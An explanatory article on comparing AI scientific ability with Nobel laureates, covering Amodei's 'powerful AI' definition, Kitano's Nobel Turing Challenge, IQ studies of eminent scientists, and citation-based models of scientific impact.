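# Nobel laureates as the human standard for measuring AI scientific ability

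## What the comparison with a Nobel Prize winner claims

The *laureate standard* compares an AI system's scientific ability with that of Nobel Prize winners. Its best-known form comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The essay describes what AI might do for medicine, poverty and government if all went well. Amodei used the term "powerful AI" instead of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which he found imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction. The first item in his definition of powerful AI is that it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. AI researchers had already been using the prize as a target for some years, but in a rather different sense.

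### Amodei's wording

Amodei writes that, in terms of "pure intelligence", a powerful AI "is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", and he lists "biology, programming, math, engineering, writing, etc." He adds that the system could prove unsolved mathematical theorems, write extremely good novels and write difficult codebases from scratch.

In a footnote he defines intelligence as "a general problem-solving capability that can be applied across diverse domains", including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He acknowledges that researchers disagree over whether one general factor (the g factor) underlies different mental skills or whether the skills are separate, and he leaves that debate for another time. The definition is more demanding than it looks, because an examination can test reasoning fairly well but reveals little about how somebody plans ten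 years of research.

The next five clauses describe other properties of the system. It has every interface that a person working at a computer has. It can work on a task for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can run laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

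The intelligence clause should be considered separately from the rest, because speed and numbers alone can produce discoveries. A million copies working at ten times human speed do ten million years of work per calendar year. If they made a prize-worthy discovery, that would not show that any one copy was more intelligent than a laureate, since ten million years of work by competent postdocs might have produced it too. A very intelligent system might also discover nothing because it lacked data or a laboratory. Amodei makes this point about particle physicists, who have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that they would do drastically better if they were superintelligent, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

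Amodei returned to the definition in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about risks. He reprinted the six clauses without the footnote on intelligence, then asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist". This is a harder standard to meet, because "any Nobel Prize winner" replaces "a Nobel Prize winner", and "smarter" becomes "much more capable", which could include energy, judgement and political skill as well as intellect.

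Journalists then loosened the comparison. *'Country of geniuses in a data center'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published in Fortune, refers to the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, which puts the machines on a par with laureates, although Amodei had described them as well above that level. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) refers to "Nobel Prize-winning genius" in chemistry, engineering and other sectors, though there is no Nobel Prize for engineering.

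### The rules of the prize

Alfred Nobel's will of 1895 set up five prizes, in physics, chemistry, physiology or medicine, literature, and peace. Sweden's central bank endowed a sixth, in economic sciences, which has separate statutes dating from 1968. Under the will, each of the three natural science prizes goes to whoever made the most important discovery in the field, though the physics prize can also be for an invention and the chemistry prize for an improvement.

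The Nobel Foundation's statutes allow at most three people to share a prize. The committees may not consider work by someone who has died, although a winner who dies before the ceremony keeps the prize. They judge a specific work, which qualifies only if experience or expert scrutiny has shown it to be of outstanding importance.

A laureate in science is a living person who, alone or with a few others, did a particular thing that specialists came to think very important. The prize rules include no test of how clever that person is. An AI system cannot currently be a laureate. Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* explains that only living people, organisations and institutions are eligible, and that the AI-related prizes of 2024 went to people. Pioneers of artificial neural networks won in physics, and the researchers behind AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of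 proteins, won in chemistry. Talk of an AI "winning a Nobel" can only mean that it made a discovery good enough to win if a person had made it.

### Three readings of "smarter"

Amodei's clause has at least three readings. On the *test-score reading*, the AI is smarter if it solves set problems better than laureates would. On the *discovery reading*, it is smarter if it makes discoveries at least as important as those that win prizes. On the *same-position reading*, it is smarter if it would do better than a laureate given the same problem, knowledge, time and resources. A single system can be smarter than laureates on one reading but not on another.

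Margit Toth is a fictional biochemist. In 1991 her freezer failed over a weekend, and when she thawed and fed her forty yeast cultures, one grew. Her colleagues attributed the growth to contamination. Toth spent the next eleven years studying that culture, with two assistants and modest grants, and found an enzyme that repairs cell membranes after freezing. Others used the enzyme to develop a way of storing donor kidneys, and Toth eventually shared the Nobel Prize in physiology or medicine.

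Suppose Toth and an AI system answer the same 300 hard questions in biology, chemistry and mathematics. The system gets 260 right and Toth gets 120, nearly all in biochemistry, because she hasn't solved a differential equation since she was a student. On the test-score reading, the AI is much smarter.

If "smarter" means having a better record of discovery, the AI is not smarter than Toth. Toth discovered the enzyme. The AI has spent two years answering researchers' questions and has produced many correct analyses, but none has changed what any other laboratory does.

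The same-position reading would put the system in Toth's laboratory in 1991, with the one living culture, the literature up to that year, her assistants and her grants. If the system proposes a repair mechanism within a week and finds the enzyme in four years, it is smarter than Toth, and its real record contains no discoveries only because nobody ever gave it such a culture. If it reaches the same conclusion as her colleagues and discards the culture, Toth is smarter, regardless of the examination results.

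Suppose the system does throw the culture out. Its owner then runs a million copies, connected to robots that freeze and thaw every mutant in a large yeast collection, and the copies find a better enzyme than hers. The system passes on the discovery reading but still fails on the same-position reading.

Amodei's words "pure intelligence", in a clause that leaves out speed and numbers, best fit the same-position reading, which holds everything but the intellect equal. But his examples of a theorem, a novel and a codebase are finished products, and judging a system by its products is close to the discovery reading. The test-score reading has the least support in the text, yet it comes naturally to anyone who pictures AI progress as moving up through the education system. Amodei pictured it this way in an interview that Patel published in 2026 as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*,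 where he described models moving from smart high-school student to smart college student to the beginnings of PhD and professional work. A Nobel Prize winner looks like the next level in that sequence, but the prize isn't awarded for passing an examination, which is largely how students move up through the education system.

The same-position reading is also hard to apply. A system trained on today's literature would already know about the enzyme, so it can't be put in the position of a researcher in 1991. Equal time is ambiguous too. For a system that works at ten times human speed, eleven years could mean eleven calendar years, enough for 110 years of human work, or it could mean eleven years of human work done in about thirteen months. The second probably fits what Amodei wrote better, because he mentions speed in a separate clause.

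### Proxies on both sides

Scientific ability is hard to measure directly, so people use a *proxy*, something they measure in place of the quality they care about. In AI research the usual proxy is a score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. The *validity* of a score is the degree to which it supports the conclusions people draw from it.

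Validity depends on the conclusion drawn from a score as much as on the test itself. Toth's 120 out of 300 is good evidence of how well she answers questions of that kind, but poor evidence of how well she does research, because it doesn't reflect what she saw in the thawed yeast. That took *research originality*, the ability to find questions, ideas or methods that are new and turn out to matter. The AI system's score doesn't measure this ability either, so the system could have a great deal of it or none and still score 260.

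The Nobel Prize is also a proxy for intellect, since it is awarded for a piece of work. It could be a good proxy, as Amodei believes that skill matters a great deal because in biology the same few people often make the major discoveries repeatedly. But if luck, timing and funding decide much of who wins, the prize could be a poor measure of intellect, and "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" would be a lower standard than it sounds.

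### What the phrase leaves open

Even once a reading is settled, how demanding the standard is depends partly on which laureate is meant, and the clause doesn't specify. It could be Albert Einstein or Toth, the laureate in the example. "A Nobel Prize winner" most naturally means a typical one, while the 2026 phrase, "any Nobel Prize winner", means the best there has been. In the clause about interfaces, Amodei uses a third standard, "the most capable humans in the world". These standards are very different if laureates differ widely in ability.

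The comparison also leaves open whether the laureate is an expert in the field being tested. Toth is a world authority on one family of enzymes but an amateur in number theory. If the system is compared with one laureate across all five of Amodei's fields, it faces a specialist in biology and an amateur in nearly everything else, and a well-read graduate student might do respectably against her. If it is compared with a top specialist in each field, it has to outperform five of the best people alive. Amodei's wording allows both readings, but the second seems closer to what he meant, because the first would make the clause rather easy to satisfy.

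The comparison has to hold only in "most" fields, and three of the five listed would be a majority. Programming, mathematics and engineering have no Nobel Prize, so under a literal reading, a system could pass by excelling in just those three, where there is no Nobel laureate to compare it with.

In fields without a Nobel Prize, other prizes can serve as the standard. The Turing Award, the main honour in computer science, is the obvious choice for programming. Geoffrey Hinton has won both it and a Nobel Prize. Grossberg writes in *Neural network models of autonomous adaptive intelligence and artificial general intelligence* that both were for Hinton's work on back propagation and deep learning, the methods behind present-day neural networks, so in this case the two awards recognised much the same achievement. Mathematics has the Abel Prize and the Fields Medal, but only the Fields Medal has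 an age limit, which is forty. Engineering has the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering and the Draper Prize. Writing has the Nobel Prize in Literature, but it is doubtful that literary judges and physicists reward comparable things.

AI may already be able to do some of Amodei's three examples of what a powerful AI could do, but not others. *AI #196*, a November 2026 newsletter by thezvi, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that dates from 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In a section on writing, the same issue says that AIs "remain remarkably bad at it". If both statements are right, AI has helped to settle one of the most famous open problems in mathematics but is nowhere near writing a good novel, and people could disagree about whether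 that amounts to "most relevant fields".

### The Nobel Turing Challenge

Eight years before Amodei's essay, Hiroaki Kitano, a systems biologist at Sony, called on AI researchers to build a system that could make biomedical discoveries "worthy of a Nobel Prize and far beyond". In *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond* (2016), he started from human limits and argued that research was still "a cottage industry". Scientists publish more than a million papers a year, far more than anyone can read. The papers leave out details that readers have to guess, and some contradict the majority without anybody knowing whether they are errors or the beginnings of a discovery.

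Kitano (2021), in *Nobel Turing Challenge*, set the goal of developing AI Scientists that work autonomously and "make major scientific discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050". He calls the prize a "symbolic target" for the level of discovery he wants. To succeed, the system must do research with a high degree of autonomy and at scale. It must also choose its topics strategically and explain to other scientists what it found and why it matters. He wants a continuous flow of discoveries, so one would not be enough.

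Kitano considers the challenge met, for practical purposes, once the Nobel committee has to worry about confusion over a candidate's identity. He compares such a candidate to Satoshi Nakamoto, the inventor of Bitcoin, whose work people took seriously although nobody had met him. He leaves open whether the machine would make its discoveries in a way quite unlike a human's or would pass the Feigenbaum Test, a variant of the Turing test that requires the machine to be indistinguishable from a top scientist.

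A series of workshops followed. Chalmers' *Nobel laureates and AI experts come together to shape the future* announced one with two chemistry laureates and Edward Feigenbaum, the computer scientist the test is named after. By 2024 the series had reached its fourth meeting, in Tokyo, according to OIST's *4th Nobel Turing Challenge Initiative Workshop*.

This is the discovery reading, and Kitano's plan shows how different it can be from a claim about intellect. Many scientists had asked him whether an AI could have the intuition to pick the right question. He answered that picking well matters because researchers are short of time and money. A machine that could generate and check enormous numbers of hypotheses would depend far less on picking well, and scientific intuition might become obsolete. Kitano describes prizewinning work as a kind of search too. In his account, Shinya Yamanaka found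 the four proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells through a search followed by an optimisation. The discovery of plastics that conduct electricity began when an intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory mistakenly used far too high a concentration of chemicals. Kitano treats that mistake as a random step outside the usual search range.

He concedes that science is harder to search than chess or Go. The space of hypotheses has no clear boundary, published descriptions are often wrong or vague, and testing a hypothesis can require a slow, costly experiment. These serious problems bring back some of the need for good judgement about what to try. But if the plan worked even in part, a machine could make a Nobel-quality discovery with less insight per hypothesis than Toth had. That machine would meet Kitano's goal but might not satisfy Amodei's first clause.

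Kitano asks for ability as well as discoveries. He wants systems that outperform the best human scientists and can make strategic choices. Specialists can at least examine the discoveries and argue over their importance, as they do for the prize. Amodei's standard is "pure intelligence," which can't be examined directly and has to be inferred from scores, products or imagined cases like Toth's.

Ross King, a Cambridge researcher who helps to organise the challenge, believes that the 2050 date is too cautious. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) calls progress "ahead of schedule". He has a stake in the project, but he also built Adam, the robot system that he credits with the first new scientific findings by a machine.

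Others have dropped the demand for autonomy. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a survey of the field, proposes a "Nobel-Turing Test" that a team of humans and AI agents can also pass, but it requires a finding that brings about a paradigm shift. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in a lecture at Oxford that an AI system could contribute, alongside people, to a Nobel-worthy discovery within twelve months, according to Mediafax's *Risc existențial. Anthropic avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea depăși oamenii*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report. Clark's version is much easier to meet than Kitano's, and a success would be weaker evidence of the machine's ability, because somebody would first have to work out how much of the discovery was the system's.

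## Intelligence test results of eminent scientists

If laureates owe their discoveries mainly to intellect, they should score higher on intelligence tests than both other scientists and the public. The American psychologist Anne Roe came closest to checking this in the late 1940s, when she gave a set of unusually hard tests to 64 leading American researchers.

### Roe's 64 scientists

Roe (1952) explained in Scientific American that panels of experts in each field picked the scientists, all of them men. They were 20 biologists, 22 physical scientists, and 22 psychologists and anthropologists. *A Study of Imagery in Research Scientists* (Roe, 1951) gives their ages as 31 to 60, with a mean of 47.7, and notes that most belonged to the National Academy of Sciences or the American Philosophical Society.

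AIP's catalogue entry for Roe's data, *Anne Roe papers*, indexes 64 scientists, and twelve of them, almost a fifth, won a Nobel Prize in science. Harold Urey, Edward Doisy, Hermann Muller, John Northrop, Wendell Stanley and Edwin McMillan had won by 1952. Linus Pauling, George Beadle, Julian Schwinger, Robert Mulliken, Luis Alvarez and John Van Vleck won later. *Annals of psychometry* (2008), a blog post that summarises Roe's results, therefore undersells the group by describing it as "not quite at the Nobel level". Roe published the scores without names, so nobody can separate the laureates' results from the rest.

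Ordinary IQ tests would have been too easy for these men. The Educational Testing Service, which produces the SAT college entrance test, supplied difficult problems for the Verbal-Spatial-Mathematical test that Roe (1951) describes in *Psychological Tests of Research Scientists*. The few physicists who tried the mathematical part found it too easy and got nearly everything right apart from careless mistakes, so Roe stopped giving it to physicists.

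The median raw scores, as *Annals of psychometry* reports them, differ a good deal by field:

| Field | Verbal | Spatial | Mathematical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 56.6 | 9.4 | 16.8 |
| Experimental physicists | 46.6 | 11.7 | no score |
| Theoretical physicists | 64.2 | 13.8 | no score |
| Psychologists | 57.7 | 11.3 | 15.6 |
| Anthropologists | 61.1 | 8.2 | 9.2 |

The typical anthropologist solved only about nine of the 30 mathematical problems but beat the typical biologist on the verbal part. The experimental physicists, who included the future laureate Alvarez, had the lowest verbal median by a wide margin. The theoretical physicists led on both parts they took. If the laureate standard is read as a test score, it therefore depends heavily on which laureate and which part of the test one picks.

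Converted to IQs, the median scores were 166 for verbal ability (range 121 to 177), 137 for spatial ability (123 to 164), and 154 for mathematical ability (128 to 194). Only six of the 64 verbal scores fell below 148, according to *IQ, Creativity and the Twisted Pear* (Towers, 1988), an article in a high-IQ society's newsletter.

### How rough the IQ conversions were

Roe had no large sample of the public for comparison, so she converted raw scores into IQs using the results of a group of PhD students at Columbia's Teachers College who took both her test and a standard IQ test. Her best scientists scored well above most of these students, so the top of the scale is an extrapolation. It also depends on standard tests that measure IQs above about 145 poorly.

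Two geneticists and a psychologist in Roe's sample got the highest mathematical score, 27 problems out of 30, which was converted to an IQ of 194. That is more than six standard deviations above the mean. On a normal curve, about one person in five billion would reach it, and the world then held about two and a half billion people. The three were surely very good at mathematics, but their score can't be interpreted as an ordinary IQ. It may be so high partly because doctoral students in education had less practice at mathematics than geneticists did, which would make the geneticists look cleverer by comparison.

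Spatial scores fell with age (a correlation of about −0.4). Many of these men would therefore probably have scored higher in their twenties, when some of them did their best work.

A bigger gap in the design is that Roe didn't give the intelligence test to ordinary university faculty for comparison, although she did give them the Rorschach inkblots, one of her personality tests. Her scores show that eminent scientists are much more able than the average person, which few people doubted, but don't directly show that they are more able than their less eminent colleagues.

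### Terman and the two rejected laureates

Lewis Terman, a Stanford psychologist and supporter of eugenics, started with clever children rather than eminent scientists. He "almost single-handedly introduced IQ testing in America", according to Stanford Magazine's *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman*. In the 1920s he selected 1,528 Californian children, most with IQs of about 140 or more, and he and his successors followed them for the rest of their lives.

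The best-known fact about the study concerns two boys who weren't in it. Nautilus, a science magazine, tells the usual version. Alvarez took Terman's test at about the age of ten and scored too low. So did William Shockley, who went on to share the 1956 physics prize for the transistor. Alvarez won in 1968, and nobody in Terman's sample ever won a Nobel Prize. (Alvarez therefore failed to qualify as a gifted child and later qualified as one of Roe's eminent physicists.)

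Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold*, accept that Terman's team screened both boys and rejected them because of their scores. They date the criticism to the early 1990s, some seventy years after the testing. They attribute the failure to select these two future laureates to the rarity of Nobel Prizes and Terman's high cutoff. Simple arithmetic supports this explanation over the moral that people usually draw from the story.

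Suppose that one child in a million wins a science Nobel, and that all of them come from the top 1% in IQ. A child in the top 1% then has a one in 10,000 chance of winning. A sample of 1,528 such children would contain 0.15 laureates on average, and about 86% of such samples would contain none. The absence of laureates from Terman's sample is therefore expected even if winning requires a high IQ.

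The two rejections are evidence that a single test at age ten is an unreliable way to select children. A boy who would average 142 over many sittings, with a typical error of five points, would score below a cutoff of 140 about one time in three, so it is unclear whether Alvarez and Shockley were really below the cutoff or had a bad day. Richard Feynman, who shared the 1965 physics prize, supposedly scored only 124 on a school IQ test. *Annals of psychometry* suggests that the test had a low ceiling and that an ordinary verbal score pulled his average down. This is a reasonable guess, because Feynman got the top score in the country in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates.

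### Restriction of range

IQ often predicts little among people who already work in a demanding profession. An effect called restriction of range can produce this result even if IQ matters just as much there as anywhere else. The result is one reason many people believe that IQ stops mattering above about 120, and that drive and creativity matter instead.

Suppose research ability correlates 0.5 with IQ in the whole population, and persistence, training, interest and other factors account for the rest. Somebody with an IQ of 130 would be a better researcher than somebody with an IQ of 100 about four times in five. Now suppose research requires an IQ of at least 130. Most researchers would then have IQs only slightly above 130. The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points in the population but only about 5 points among people above 130. Between two researchers with IQs of 135 and 140, the one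 with the higher IQ would be better only about 55 times in 100, because a five-point lead is small compared with their other differences.

The correlation among researchers is

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation in the population and $u$ is the spread of IQs among researchers divided by the spread in the population. With $r = 0.5$ and $u$ about one third, $r'$ is 0.19. IQ accounts for 25% of the variation in research ability among people in general but under 4% among researchers. Yet an extra IQ point is worth exactly as much as it was before. A researcher at 160 has the same expected lead over one at 130 as that person has over the average member of the public.

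The same numbers help to explain why the greatest scientists needn't have the highest IQs. In this example, the one person in a million with the highest research ability has an IQ of about 136 on average, because somebody that exceptional is usually high in all the other factors too. Terman's cutoff would have excluded many such people. Roe's spatial median of 137 is close to this average, but her verbal median of 166 is far above it, so either the true correlation is much higher than 0.5 or her conversion of verbal scores to IQs inflated them.

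### Differences within the top 1%

A test with a high enough ceiling can solve part of the problem. *A Century of Findings on Intellectual Precocity* (2016) notes that the top 1%, with IQs from about 137 to over 200, covers more than a third of the range of ability. An ordinary test doesn't distinguish among these people. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which began in the early 1970s, did so by giving the SAT, a test meant for school leavers, to children under 13.

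Camilla Benbow, one of the study's leaders, compared the top and bottom quarters of this top 1% on 37 educational measures over ten years. The top quarter did substantially better on more than 90% of them. Her team later searched for patents and scientific publications by 1,586 participants and grouped them by whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. In each group, the share with at least one patent or publication rose with the mathematics score from before the age of 13. This result is hard to reconcile with a threshold at 120, because everyone in the comparison was far above it. It also weakens the suggestion that high scorers do well only because their scores get them into graduate school.

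Medical Xpress (2016) reports on 259 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for their age in a similar talent search at Duke University. By age 40, 37% had doctorates, 9% held at least one patent and 7.5% were tenured professors. For comparison, the Fordham Institute, an education think tank, says barely 2% of the general population has a PhD. The institute also describes another group of 320 people at the same level, 63% of whom held advanced degrees by age 38.

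Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2015), in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, followed about 1,650 SMPY members from the broader top 1% for four decades. They had produced 7,572 refereed articles and 681 patents, or roughly five articles and 0.4 patents each, and 4.1% had tenure at a major research university. This 4.1% can't be compared directly with the 7.5% above for the top 0.01%, because the 7.5% includes tenure at any college and that group was about ten years younger.

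*Annals of psychometry* concludes that higher ability keeps helping, even at the highest levels. It puts the average IQ of a science PhD at about 130. If IQ made no difference above that level, Roe's eminent scientists should also have averaged about 130, but they scored much higher. The argument is good in principle, but it compares a figure from ordinary tests with Roe's extrapolated ones. Her verbal median supports it far better than her spatial median, which is only seven points above 130. The SMPY results are stronger support for the conclusion because SMPY ranked everyone with the same test, decades before the outcomes.

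Those results describe groups, however, and more than nine in ten of the 259 had no patent by 40, although hardly anyone their age had scored higher. A patent or a journal article is also a much smaller achievement than a Nobel Prize, so the claim that higher ability still helps at the level of laureates is an extrapolation, though probably a correct one. Higher measured intelligence seems to raise the odds of important work at every level studied, but it falls far short of determining who does it.

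### Why a human IQ doesn't carry over to an AI

If a language model solved every problem on Roe's test, it would be smarter than the twelve laureates in her study, judged by test scores. We could conclude that it has more of whatever made them good scientists only if we assumed that the test measures the same thing in the model as in the laureates.

Psychologists call this property *measurement invariance*. A test has it for two groups if people of equal ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, $P(X \mid \theta, G) = P(X \mid \theta)$, where $X$ is the answer, $\theta$ is the ability and $G$ is the group. Roe's test may have lacked it even among humans. An anthropologist who hadn't done algebra for thirty years and a geneticist who used it weekly could have had equal mathematical talent but very different scores.

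The differences between a person and a model are much larger. Vocabulary is a good measure of intelligence in people partly because everyone encounters a limited number of words, and quicker people work out the meanings of more of them. A model has trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes, so its vocabulary is a poor measure of how quickly it infers meanings. Repeating a long string of digits backwards is hard for people because they have to hold the digits in mind, whereas a model still has them in its input.

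On a test with 20 vocabulary questions and 20 unfamiliar puzzles, a person might get 13 and 12 right, and a model 20 and 5. Both score 25 out of 40, so a table of norms would give them the same IQ. For the person, that IQ supports a forecast about how well she will learn a new job, because thousands of earlier test-takers with similar scores went on to learn jobs. None of them had the model's pattern of strengths, so there is no basis for making the same forecast about the model.

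Reading a test's questions isn't enough to establish what it measures. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a note on test theory, objects to the common practice of having competent judges read two tests and decide whether they measure the same thing, because even one test built to a single plan may contain items that don't measure what its designers intended. The evidence has to come from the pattern of answers, and a model's pattern may differ from a human's on questions that look suitable for both.

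*Leakage* is a separate problem, in which a system gets the answers from its training data, the prompt or its tools. If a model has memorised the answers to half of a 60-question test and can solve 40% of the others, it gets 30 plus 12 right and scores 70%, although its true level is 40%. Leakage is especially likely with published intelligence tests and with practice books that contain near-copies of the questions.

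New, unpublished questions would prevent most of the leakage but wouldn't make the test invariant. For that, researchers would need to give many AI systems the same test and see whether the higher scorers go on to do better research, similar to what SMPY did with children.

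## Ability and luck in the career records of laureates

Publication records are a closer measure of research ability than intelligence tests, because they list what a scientist produced and give a rough idea of how much others used it. They can also help show how much of a great career was luck.

### The Q model

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues studied physicists who published in the Physical Review journals between 1893 and 2010. They started with almost 237,000 authors and kept 2,887 who had published for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers in total and at least one every five years. They measured a paper's impact by the citations it received from other Physical Review papers in its first ten years.

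Most of these physicists published their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers because they wrote many of their papers then. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the order of each person's papers, keeping the number per year the same, the most-cited papers still came at the same ages. Under what they call the random-impact rule, the most-cited paper of somebody who writes 50 is as likely to be the third as the forty-seventh. Frank Wilczek won the 2004 physics prize for the first paper he ever published, and John Fenn shared the 2002 chemistry prize for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire.

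The rule also held in six other disciplines, and *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) confirmed it in further data on creative work. But it may not hold for originality. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak disruption in scientific careers* used a disruption score, which is high when later papers cite a work without citing the earlier papers it built on. On average, researchers published their most disruptive work earlier than chance would predict.

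The random-impact rule concerns when a scientist's best paper comes, and a great scientist's best paper could still be far better than anyone else's. Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which every paper's impact comes from the same lottery, whoever writes it. It failed, partly because physicists with one very highly cited paper tended to have well-cited other papers too. They then gave each scientist a personal factor:

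$$c = Q \times p$$

Here $c$ is the paper's citations and $Q$ is a number that stays the same throughout a scientist's career. The luck, $p$, is drawn anew for each paper, from a distribution that is the same for everyone. On a logarithmic scale the two add up, so $\ln c = \ln Q + \ln p$. A scientist's $Q$ can then be estimated by averaging over all of her papers, so that the luck mostly cancels out:

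$$Q = e^{\langle \ln c \rangle - \mu_p}$$

where $\langle \ln c \rangle$ is her average log citations and $\mu_p$ is the average of $\ln p$ for everybody. Logarithms keep one huge success from dominating the estimate. If one of her 50 papers had 1,000 citations instead of 10, her estimated $Q$ would rise by only about 10%. Three physicists who had each written about 100 papers came out with values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49.

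The variance of $\ln p$ (luck) was 0.93 and that of $\ln Q$ (ability) was 0.21, so luck accounts for about 82% of the variation in the citations of single papers. But over a career of 50 papers, the variance of the average luck falls to about 0.02, and $Q$ accounts for roughly 92% of the differences between scientists' averages.

"Luck" in this model means everything that varies from one paper to the next. The model assumes that scientists pick projects at random, but choosing a good problem is a large part of research originality. Skill at choosing problems raises a scientist's $Q$ only if she chooses well repeatedly, and a single brilliant choice counts as luck. For example, when Toth, the fictional biochemist, decided to keep her one living yeast culture, that decision would be part of $p$.

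### How well Q picks out laureates

Sinatra and colleagues ranked the physicists by $Q$ and checked how near the top the Nobel laureates came. They did the same with total citations, citations of the best paper, number of papers, and the h-index (the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each). Ranking by $Q$ identified the laureates most accurately, ranking by number of papers did worst, and the other three performed about equally well. An estimate of $Q$ from early papers alone also outperformed the other measures.

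A good ranking can still identify laureates poorly, because they are so rare. Suppose that 25 of the 2,887 physicists had won the prize, and a cutoff on $Q$ included 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. The group above the cutoff would contain 20 laureates and 143 others, so about seven in eight of the physicists in it would have no prize.

It is also unclear what $Q$ measures, since it is built from citations, which fame can raise. *How citation boosts promote scientific paradigm shifts and Nobel Prizes* covers 124 laureates and reports that after a landmark paper, other scientists cited the same author's older papers more. If this effect were large in the physics data, $Q$ should rise as people become known. Sinatra and colleagues compared $Q$ between the two halves of 823 careers and found that for 95% of them the difference was no bigger than chance would produce. This is decent evidence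 against a big effect of late fame, but it does not rule out advantages that someone has from the start. A physicist who trains in a famous group and stays in well-funded laboratories could have a high, steady $Q$ for that reason.

Sinatra and colleagues accept this. They don't know how $Q$ depends on education, institution, gender or the size of the field, and they point out that the mathematics is the same whatever $Q$ reflects. But they found that leaving out any one collaborator made little difference.

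*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) questions whether explaining the data requires a personal factor at all. Studies of misprints that spread from one reference list to another suggest that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. A simple model of random copying contradicts the physics data, but the author argues that an upgraded version could also explain why some people's papers keep doing well. Citations would then partly reflect which papers others had already cited. $Q$ is best understood as a lasting personal advantage in getting cited, and intellect is probably one of several causes.

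### A better scientist against many good ones

Suppose scientist A has twice the $Q$ of scientist B, each writes 50 papers, and $\ln p$ is normal with a standard deviation of 1. These numbers are close to the estimates for physicists, for whom the standard deviation of $\ln p$ was 0.96. About one physicist in fifteen has at least twice the typical $Q$.

If we compare one random paper by each, B's is better 31% of the time. For their best papers, we need the chance that the highest of B's 50 draws beats the highest of A's after A gets a head start of $\ln 2$, or 0.69:

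$$P = \int 50\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{49}\,\Phi(x - \ln 2)^{50}\,dx \approx 0.14$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. B's best paper beats A's about one time in seven.

Now suppose there are twenty Bs, each with 50 papers. A writes the best of all 1,050 papers only 29% of the time. She is about eight times as likely to write it as any particular B, but 71% of the time one of the Bs does. A prize for the best paper would therefore usually go to someone with half of A's $Q$.

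Extra papers can also make up for a lower $Q$, but it takes many of them. B would need to write about 350 papers, seven times as many as A, to have an even chance of beating her best one. An AI system with half of A's $Q$ could match her best work by running seven copies, which would meet the standard on the discovery reading but not on the same-position reading.

### What laureates' records look like

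*A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2019) compiles the publications of 545 of the 590 people who won science prizes up to 2016. It contains 93,394 papers, including 874 prize-winning ones. The group titled its commentary on the data *Nobel laureates are almost the same as us*, but Northwestern University announced the group's analysis under the title *Nobel prizewinners have different career patterns than peers* (2020). Both titles are defensible, because laureates' careers have much the same shape as other scientists' but reach a higher level.

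Future laureates outperform their peers early in their careers. *Scientific elite revisited* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2020) compared each laureate who began publishing after 1960 with 20 randomly chosen scientists who started in the same discipline and year. In their first five years, the future laureates published almost twice as many papers and produced hit papers, those in the top 1% for citations in their field and year, at more than six times the rate. A substantial gap remained after excluding laureates whose prize-winning work fell in those five years. The comparison scientists had long careers and well-kept Google Scholar profiles, so they were probably better than average, which makes the gap more impressive.

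The Q model gives a rough estimate of how rare a sixfold hit rate is. If the comparison scientists wrote a hit about once in 100 papers, a scientist would need a $Q$ about 2.7 times the typical one to reach six times that rate. By the physics estimates, about one scientist in sixty has a $Q$ that high. Laureates are far rarer, so many scientists appear to have a laureate's $Q$ without the prize.

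The timing of laureates' best work is less unusual. When Li and colleagues removed the prize-winning papers, each laureate's three best remaining papers fell at random places in the sequence of their publications, as they do for other scientists. The prize-winning papers come early, contrary to the random-impact rule, but the researchers suspect a selection effect, because someone who makes a great discovery at 30 is more likely to live to receive the prize than someone who makes it at 65.

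The average citation impact of laureates' papers also fell by 11.1% in the year after the prize, but recovered by the fourth year. The drop was 18.1% for physicists and 4.8% for chemists. If citations followed fame, they should have risen, so Li and colleagues conclude that scientists pay attention to quality rather than status. That seems too strong, because many laureates changed subject at about the same time. Jean-Marie Lehn, a chemistry laureate of 1987, moved into self-assembly, on which he had never published. Even a famous scientist's papers may attract fewer citations when the topic is new to him, and they might have attracted even fewer without the prize.

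### Hot streaks

The Q model assumes that a scientist's ability never changes, but careers vary more than it predicts. When Sinatra and colleagues used physicists' first 20 papers to predict their later h-indexes, the true value fell within two standard deviations of the prediction for 71% of the physicists. With a well-calibrated model, the figure would be about 95%.

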